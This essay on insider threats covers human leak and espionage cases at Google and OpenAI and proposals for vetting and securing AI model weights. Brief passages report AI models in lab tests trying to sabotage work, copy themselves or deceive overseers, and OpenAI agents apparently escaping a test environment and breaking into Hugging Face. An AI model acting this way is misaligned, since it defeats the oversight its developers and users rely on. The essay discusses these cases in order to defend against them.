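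The insider-threat hubs have created new collections of sensitive information, including polygraph reports, financial records and logs of what people do at their desks. The 2012 policy restricts access to authorised staff, but they are insiders too. In May 2025 prosecutors accused Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist who worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency's own insider-threat division, of trying to give secrets to a foreign government. They said he had copied classified information by hand onto notepaper, which computer monitoring could not easily detect. The FBI found out through a tip. The case suggests why Bunn and Sagan had recommended especially close checks on people who know how an organisation protects itself.

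### Research on human and AI insiders

Researchers who study insider threats for the government have become more sceptical of purely technical answers. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on 35 years of studies, many by the Pentagon's personnel-security research centre, and argues for more attention to human behaviour and social science. Teixeira's case supports this view, because the people around him had the important information and chose not to pass it on.

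Agencies are now giving similar access to artificial intelligence systems. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report that AI models run on classified Pentagon networks and that the department's GenAI.mil service has had over 1.3 million users. They point out that most insider-threat rules were written for people and may not cover a model that leaks or sabotages something by itself. In laboratory tests, models have sometimes tried to sabotage work, copy themselves or deceive the people overseeing them, though Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave the same way in real use. They recommend testing models before deployment, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they could do if testing and monitoring fail.

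The claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people is overstated. A model has no debts or foreign relatives to investigate, so most of what continuous vetting looks for is irrelevant. But an agency can test the same model thousands of times in invented situations, which it could never do with an employee. The two-person rule is easier to apply to models, since a human can approve their most dangerous actions without first deciding whether to trust them.

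## Leaks and suspected spying at AI companies

Private companies develop the most advanced AI models, and most of their staff do not need government clearances. Each company decides for itself whom to trust and how closely to watch them. A company's most valuable secret may be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. It also has to protect its source code, research methods, business plans and the designs of the computer systems it trains models on.

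Four cases at Google and OpenAI have become public since 2024. Only one had gone to trial by December 2026, so much of the evidence in the others is untested.

### Linwei Ding

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 to study and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software in Google's AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said that he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The trade secrets therefore concerned the hardware and software used to train large models rather than the models themselves.

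Prosecutors' count of the files grew from over 500 in 2024 to more than 1,000 in 2025. Around June 2022, soon after the uploads began, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. In a document from that November, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China, an intern used his identity card at Google several times to make it look as if he was in his office. Government insider-threat teams collect door records as evidence, but in his case those records would have been misleading.

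According to the 2024 indictment, Google questioned Ding in December 2023 after it detected him uploading more files from China. It found the earlier uploads only at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The first upload had taken place about 19 months earlier. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he also downloaded the material to a personal computer in December 2023. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

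In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the thefts "a calculated breach of trust". But in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge found too little evidence of this for the period when Ding was copying the files. Ding applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government only later in 2023.

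The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, a total of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

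### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relays a report that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*, OpenAI was already advertising for an "insider risk investigator" by mid-January, after a series of leaks around the brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

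Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had earlier written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members. He said the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his leaving.

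Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the document and the investigators' findings. If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI used its leak rules to remove someone who wanted it to take spying more seriously. If OpenAI is right, he broke a rule that applied to everyone, and his security warnings did not excuse him.

### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had investigated a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Balesni was working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning and notice signs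 of misbehaviour.

The Free Press Journal, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the inquiry began after a September article about OpenAI's new model, Astra, described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. That month, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages.

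Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak by themselves. Someone passing on secrets might use them, but so might anyone who does not want private conversations to stay on a phone.

OpenAI told AFP on the day of the dismissals that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The researchers published an open letter to board members and safety committees on 8 October, and the company replied the next day. Financial Express reproduces the reply, in which OpenAI's research leaders said they had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was.

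In the letter, the researchers denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also gave an account of the reasons OpenAI had offered:

- Korbak said managers told him that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. They gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents.
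- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. They did not, and she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she told the executive immediately.

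These accounts come from people with a strong interest in the outcome, but they are detailed enough for OpenAI to contradict. Its leaders said they generally keep employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything. That policy is normal, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the company identified a leaker. The three stated reasons are quite different. OpenAI may have had a separate case against each researcher, or it may have kept its main evidence private.

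### Abdulrahman Alfozan

OpenAI hired Alfozan as an engineer in July 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* describes him as a Saudi national and permanent US resident who had spent five years at Meta. On 30 September 2026 staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter it. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports, citing a court filing, that executives had met government officials there around that time.

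OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the recorder and work out who had planted it. The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder. However, footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room on nearly a dozen occasions that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). On 5 October a newly installed camera filmed a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. CBS News reports that security staff also opened a bag he had left in another room that day and found a similar recorder. (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes the footage as showing him planting the first one, but staff had already found it by then.)

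The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his wife and baby son on one-way tickets. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors say he installed the recorder on 28 September, so staff found it within about two days. But in November prosecutors told the court that his personal computer held recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings from throughout September. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, relaying the Financial Times, puts the total at more than 160 hours, including at least one meeting with a foreign government. If this is right, the recording had gone on for about three weeks before anyone noticed. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug,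 US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors also found he had apparently uploaded some recordings to an online storage service and photographed a confidential document about a business partnership.

The indictment of 27 October accuses Alfozan of intercepting oral communications. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment does not accuse him of stealing trade secrets or of economic espionage. Prosecutors have also not charged him with acting as a foreign agent. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent.

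The suspicion that Alfozan was spying rests mainly on his Saudi contacts. Prosecutors say a member of the royal family urged him on WhatsApp to join a Saudi AI initiative and wrote, "Saudi needs you more than the US!" Alfozan agreed but wanted to stay until his OpenAI shares vested. Prosecutors also say he searched for information about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, while he was in contact with the communications minister. After his arrest, his wife and son left the country on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought.

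Much of this may have an innocent explanation. Alfozan was a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm and had said on a podcast that he hoped to work in Saudi Arabia again. The minister had attended a round table he hosted. Someone in his position would probably know Saudi officials whether or not he was spying for them. His lawyers deny that he has any covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

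If prosecutors have described the files accurately, he sorted the recordings by date and subject, which curiosity about gadgets does not easily explain. But the sorting does not show that he gave the recordings to anyone.

The attorney general, Todd Blanche, went further than the charge, calling the case an alleged attempt "to steal sensitive communications" and a threat to national security. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail in October, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay whatever bail the court set, but on 24 November he agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports his remark that, at that point, the court had "no spy story" before it. Judge Chhabria, who had thrown out Ding's espionage convictions, had also questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence of a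 more serious crime.

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. Alfozan's lawyer says his client is complying with all the release conditions, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports that jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

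### How the cases compare

| Case | Access | Material at issue | What raised the alarm | Time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Designs of Google's AI data centres | More than 1,000 files | New uploads, then news of his company | About 19 months |
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI's safety research | A brainstorming document, by his account | Unclear | Unclear |
| Three researchers | Safety work and, for Wang, an executive's email | Details of model designs, which they deny leaking | A news article | Weeks, if OpenAI suspected the right people |
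| Alfozan | OpenAI's offices, but not the executive room | Recordings of dozens of meetings, according to prosecutors | The discovery of a recorder | Two days for the recorder; about three weeks for the recordings |

Ding is closest to the volunteer spy, although he was mainly working for himself. Nobody is known to have asked him to copy the files, and he began before Rongshu offered him a job. A background check in 2019 would probably have revealed nothing, since he started copying three years later. Controls on where files could go had a much better chance of working, because he was allowed to see Google's designs at work but had no good reason to put them in a personal account.

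Alfozan's type depends on facts that no court has established. He would be a recruited agent if Saudi officials had asked him to make recordings, and a volunteer if he had made them unasked, intending to offer them. If his lawyers are right, he was neither. Prosecutors accuse him of recording meetings that he had no right to attend, which would have made him easier to catch than a spy like Ana Montes, who only had to remember what she read at her desk.

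If one of the three researchers did give the Astra story to a journalist, that person was most likely the type who discloses on principle, since all three had campaigned to keep AI systems open to outside scrutiny. The three say they were doing their jobs, which would mean they fit none of the types. Wang's mistake with the inbox would count as carelessness at most. Aschenbrenner might have been careless or acted on principle, or the document might not have been sensitive. A loyalty investigation would have been little use against any of these four people, since nobody has publicly accused them of wanting to help a rival.

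None of the cases involves sabotage by a person, and none involves a known theft of model weights.

The cases of Ding and Alfozan do not justify a rule about nationality. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to Antena 3, so a ban on Saudis would have excluded only him and would look accurate in hindsight if he is guilty. A ban on Chinese nationals would exclude a large share of the industry's best researchers, almost all of whom have presumably stolen nothing.

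Four cases are also far too few to show how common each type is. Companies can deal with a suspected insider privately, so the public tends to learn of a case only when prosecutors bring charges or the insider protests. Three of the four cases come from OpenAI, which might mean it has more leaks, looks harder for them or attracts more press attention.

### Warnings about recruitment

Before Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI was training employees to recognise spies. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes one training scenario, in which a spy keeps turning up at a playground with a child, befriends an OpenAI employee who is there with their own child, and gradually asks about work. The company also warns that recruiters may offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce employees. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

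To guard against carelessness, OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case someone has compromised the cleaners.

This advice is easy to follow and probably worthwhile, but nobody has published evidence of how well it works. Most employees in the MITRE experiment did not report the simulated recruitment messages. The warnings also only help when an employee does not want to be recruited, because someone who wants the money has no reason to report the offer. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

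Prosecutors describe the Saudi royal's messages to Alfozan as open invitations to work in Saudi Arabia, which do not resemble the playground story either. AI companies try to hire each other's engineers all the time, so an employee may not think such an offer is worth reporting, and they will often be right.

Some security consultants believe the threat is much larger than the known cases suggest. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," said Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies. He gave no evidence for the number, and his firm benefits when companies are worried. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-risk software, argues more persuasively that employers often verify who someone is and then trust whatever that person does. This approach misses people who change after they are hired, as Herbig and Wiskoff's study of American spies suggests most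 spies do.

### Two inquiries in the same weeks

OpenAI's two investigations in 2026 overlapped. The security team questioned the safety researchers in September, when Alfozan was allegedly recording meetings. Staff found the recorder on 30 September, and OpenAI dismissed the researchers the next day. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, the day OpenAI published its reply to the researchers' letter.

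The public evidence does not show that OpenAI missed a more serious threat in the executive conference room because it was reading safety researchers' messages. OpenAI has not disclosed how many investigators worked on each case, whether any worked on both, or whether the leak inquiry delayed a search of the building. According to Antena 3, a routine check found the recorder, so that part of the security system was still working during the leak inquiry. The inquiry may even have made the security team more alert.

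Showing that the leak inquiry drew effort away from finding spies would require staffing records or evidence of a postponed check. Even then, it would matter that investigators had a published article to explain in September but no sign of a recorder until the end of the month.

The researchers' dismissals were also not a response to Alfozan's arrest, which came eight days later. The Free Press Journal wrongly places the arrest weeks before the dismissals. The recorder was discovered the day before OpenAI's decision on 1 October, so the discovery could have influenced it, but the company had been investigating the three researchers for weeks and nobody has produced evidence of a connection.

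### Do leak inquiries discourage safety warnings?

The three researchers argue that their dismissals will harm safety work even among people who keep their jobs. In their letter, they wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew which activities OpenAI allowed, especially in work with outside experts. METR needs employees to explain what happened inside the company, so it may miss problems if they become more guarded. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from working with METR.

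OpenAI's leaders replied that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said that employees debate safety every day, that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also said they were finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and were still committed to placing assessors inside the company, one of the researchers' requests (Associated Press, 2026).

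Some evidence supports OpenAI. All three researchers had been posting publicly about AI safety in the weeks before they lost their jobs. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated public criticism for some time, but it could still have retaliated over what an employee told METR.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders, including those OpenAI has asked for help, even if OpenAI's motives were exactly as it described. Employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid doing it themselves, so the safest course is to say less. The government's loyalty hearings had a similar problem when employees could not see the evidence against them, although a company has much less power than a government.

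The evidence of such an effect comes mainly from the researchers' account of their former colleagues. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or counted their contacts with evaluators before and after October. In 2024 Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company. Several resigned because they had lost confidence in its leaders, so distrust was already a problem, but their departures provide little evidence about the effect of leak inquiries.

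OpenAI cannot simply exempt safety work from its rules on leaks. The design described in the Astra article was both a commercial secret, because it improved the model's performance, and a safety concern, because it made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. An employee who disclosed it to warn the public might also give a competitor valuable information. If citing safety were enough to excuse any disclosure, spies could use the same excuse.

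A clearer rule would reduce the problem. OpenAI could specify in writing what employees may tell an evaluator such as METR, name someone who can quickly approve other disclosures, and give written reasons when it dismisses a person for sharing too much. Researchers would then have less to fear from ordinary contact with outsiders. Investigators could also notice secret contacts more easily, because employees would have a record of the permitted ones.

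## Proposals for vetting and access control at AI companies

Someone could copy an AI company's model weights, pass on research ideas they remember from a conversation, or secretly change its safeguards. Since 2024, researchers, officials and campaigners have proposed measures ranging from requiring a second person's approval for sensitive operations to keeping foreign staff away from the best models. Most work much better against some of these threats than others.

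### Weights, ideas and sabotage

AI Frontiers notes that anyone with unrestricted access to a large model's weights could copy them easily. But the weights can take up terabytes, which helps the defenders if the only connection out of the secure area is slow. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. A page of notes on a training method would get out in a fraction of a second, and a researcher could also just remember it.

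Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing its weights. They can train a smaller model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation, and researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Vetting employees does not prevent this, because the attacker may be an ordinary customer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed him. He argued that secret training methods could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power. He thought that thousands of people at AI companies had access to the most important secrets, although only dozens at any one company needed the details of a particular method. A company can limit how many people learn a method, but it then has to rely on them to keep it secret. Some trading firms have managed this. People at these firms told Aschenbrenner that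 they could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms have kept it.

Trusted staff could also commit sabotage. Engineers need permission to change code and training data, so one of them could weaken a safeguard or plant a hidden flaw without taking anything out of the building. A second engineer can review each change, but may miss a subtle flaw unless they know the code as well as its author does.

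AI companies also have ordinary business secrets. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, points out in Mint's *AI national security threat* that a spy may only want to know what a company is working on and who its partners are. A hidden recorder could pick that up without access to a model.

### RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of security for AI companies in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The first is enough to stop amateur hackers. The fifth, SL5, should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Such a state might assign 1,000 people to hack the network, recruit employees and tamper with hardware at the same time.

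In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who had led the RAND study, proposed a national programme to reach this level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, started work in March 2025 and published a draft standard a year later. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but their companies have not necessarily adopted it. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team behind the standard is now building mock SL5 data centres with AI companies.

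*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping model weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that itself has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that staff had tested and signed. Its outgoing connection would be too slow for anyone to copy a model through it, so staff would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model at several sites, which the draft lists as an open problem.

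The draft also applies the two-person rule to the weights. Two people would have to approve each operation on them, at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group. The company could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two, so neither could act alone. The rule makes sense because, as the draft points out, private companies can't vet people well enough to stop a capable state from placing or recruiting an insider.

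It is less clear how many employees these rules would affect. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most of the work at AI companies needs no direct access to a full model's weights, so only small groups would have to accept the strictest rules. The draft of March 2026 looks more demanding, because it puts every access point to the internal research network inside secure rooms that only people at the highest level of trust may enter without an escort. Unless a company gave that level to most of its researchers, many of them would need an escort to use the network. A later version of the screening rule, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, mentions only unescorted access to the weight enclaves, so the group may have narrowed the requirement.

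### Grading the checks by possible harm

Under the draft standard, a company would give every job one of five sensitivity levels, depending on the job's access to the most important models and systems.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Background form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
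| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Reporting travel; following the two-person rule |
| 5 | Interviews and intensive monitoring of sensitive work | Special rules for handling weights; restrictions after leaving |

The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at level 5, the highest. That difference is small given how much more harm someone at level 5 could do.

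Employees at every level would also fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form that applicants for government clearances complete. This seems excessive for people who never work with a model. Companies that expect foreign states to attack them would also hold a collection of personal information like the one hackers stole from the Office of Personnel Management.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a simpler scheme with three levels of vetting. For most foreign employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether they are on government restriction lists. It would look more closely at people who use unreleased models or test whether models can help with weapons or cyber attacks. The most rigorous checks would cover the few who can move model weights or disable safeguards. For them, the company would use the government's security clearance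 guidelines, which consider factors such as debt and foreign influence, and would continue the checks after hiring.

The middle grade's test comes from American arms-export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from access. Screeners look instead for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their citizens. This is much fairer than a ban, but a Chinese researcher's weekly calls to her parents qualify as continuing contact, and if screeners count such calls against people, they will exclude most Chinese researchers anyway. Undeclared business interests are a better warning sign, and a search for them might have exposed Linwei Ding's Chinese company earlier.

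### Technology control plans

Companies that make weapons, aircraft and computer chips already employ foreign nationals on work that export law covers. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A technology control plan is a company's written procedure for deciding who may see which technology. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management's commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

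Just Security argues that AI companies should adopt these plans but add a record of what employees ask their internal models and what the models answer. An aircraft manufacturer can record who opened a controlled drawing, but an AI model may produce controlled information that was never in any file, for example during a test of whether it can help design a weapon.

Some employees would still need an export licence. Each application covers one person, and the company has to keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Citizens of partner countries sometimes qualify for an exception to the licence requirement, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. For information under the stricter arms-export rules, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens, so a company would probably have to keep them out of certain weapons-related tests altogether.

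Technology control plans are a sensible way to comply with export law, and their records could help investigators find any spy. But their screening covers only foreign nationals, so it would have missed Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who were both Americans.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

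The government was reacting to a reported weakness in the models' safeguards, not to a suspected spy at Anthropic, and keeping foreign employees out did not fix that weakness. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports said that another American company had told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws.

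A second letter on 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted organisations and those organisations' foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

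The department's authority to issue the order is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown explains that the government had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

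According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The withdrawal did not settle whether the department could do the same to another company.

### Limits on foreign nationals

Some people want a permanent restriction. Kremer argues that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information and that the industry has too little federal oversight. Just Security cites a report that administration officials considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models but left the ban out of a June executive order after companies objected.

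Such a ban would affect a large part of the workforce, though the available figures measure different things:

| Share | Group | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated | Leading AI researchers based in the United States | July 2023 |
| 38% with a first degree from China | Researchers who published at leading AI conferences | 2024 |
| Nearly 50% originally from China, judged by first degree | Roughly the top 20% of AI researchers | Cited in April 2025 |

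The first figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, and the other two from MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent. All three reached the public debate second-hand, through Just Security and AI Frontiers. None is a count of foreign nationals at AI companies, which do not publish such figures. Someone with a Chinese degree may since have become an American citizen, and an American who studied in London could count as foreign-educated.

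Just Security reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. That figure seems too high unless it refers to a small elite, since many AI researchers work in China.

China recruits researchers through state programmes, so some of those excluded by a ban would probably take their skills there, as Qian Xuesen did.

A ban would also leave gaps. Export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens, so a limit based on it would not have covered Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room. A ban would not protect senior Americans from approaches by foreign agents either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, acknowledged that month an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence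 asset. The suspicion suggests that companies should include executives in their most careful checks, although it is not evidence that he told her any secrets.

### Government clearances and California's rule

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes basing the rules on how dangerous a model is. Low-risk models would remain unregulated, and companies would have to do more testing and disclosure for intermediate ones. People working on high-risk models would need federal vetting and a clearance. *Situational Awareness* goes further and calls for regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" for staff on the most advanced projects.

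Government investigators can check intelligence files that a private company cannot see. The SL5 Task Force accepts that a formal partnership with the government would provide the strongest assurance but might require new legal authority. Aschenbrenner says that only the government can threaten to jail people for leaking.

A government check can take months or years, a serious problem for companies competing to hire the same engineers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that the Pentagon's clearance agency is using AI to make many small decisions before a human reviews them. AI may shorten the wait, but it cannot supply reliable records from a country that refuses to share them. Polygraph tests would add little because, when spies are rare, most people who fail one are innocent.

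The government has taken a modest step towards helping AI companies vet staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting, so the agencies could comply without providing any. The deadline passed on 3 October, and it is unclear whether any company has received such help.

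Government help could also get around a problem in California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters. If an employer there hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate's character or background, state law requires the employer to describe the inquiry in writing, get the candidate's written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to show a possible spy what investigators know.

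Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Alternatively, Congress could override the California rule for a small number of sensitive jobs. Either change would help companies use secret evidence but would recreate a problem from Truman's loyalty hearings, where people could not correct accusations they were not allowed to see. If Congress makes an exception, it should let an outsider with a security clearance examine the evidence and hear the candidate's side.

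### Developments since September 2026

On 29 September two senators introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff, manage insider threats and protect their weights. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the bill would cover contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if the supplier or the developer of its model had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. Suppliers would have to recertify their reports every 90 days and tell the Pentagon about acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill does not set a minimum standard for vetting.

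The White House's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. It set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said AI companies had to guard against both commercial and state espionage, but announced no vetting rules.

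Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to push for national security legislation on AI, but considers its scope and timing uncertain because the president is still a Republican. As of 1 December, the push for tighter controls in the year-end defence bill was about AI chip exports.

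Companies have been hiring their own counterintelligence experts, including former US intelligence officers (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that most counterintelligence jobs at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia pay between $200,000 and about $500,000. Former intelligence officers should be better than ordinary corporate security staff at recognising a recruitment attempt, but they no longer have the legal powers or access to secret files that they had in government.

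### A protected way to raise safety concerns

Vetting is unlikely to stop someone who discloses information on principle, but a protected channel would give them an alternative to leaking. The company would name recipients for restricted safety information, such as a board committee, an outside evaluator and a government office. Employees could take information to them without a manager's permission, and the company could not punish them for it. The recipients would have to keep commercial secrets.

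The channel should protect only the report itself, so that an employee who has complained about safety cannot claim protection for copying the weights. As with complaints to government inspectors general, the company should keep these messages out of routine monitoring, because the extensive records that the SL5 draft and technology control plans call for would otherwise reveal who had complained. The Senate bill would not create such a channel, because it would require companies to report but would not protect employees who do.

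### Lockdown or risk-based vetting?

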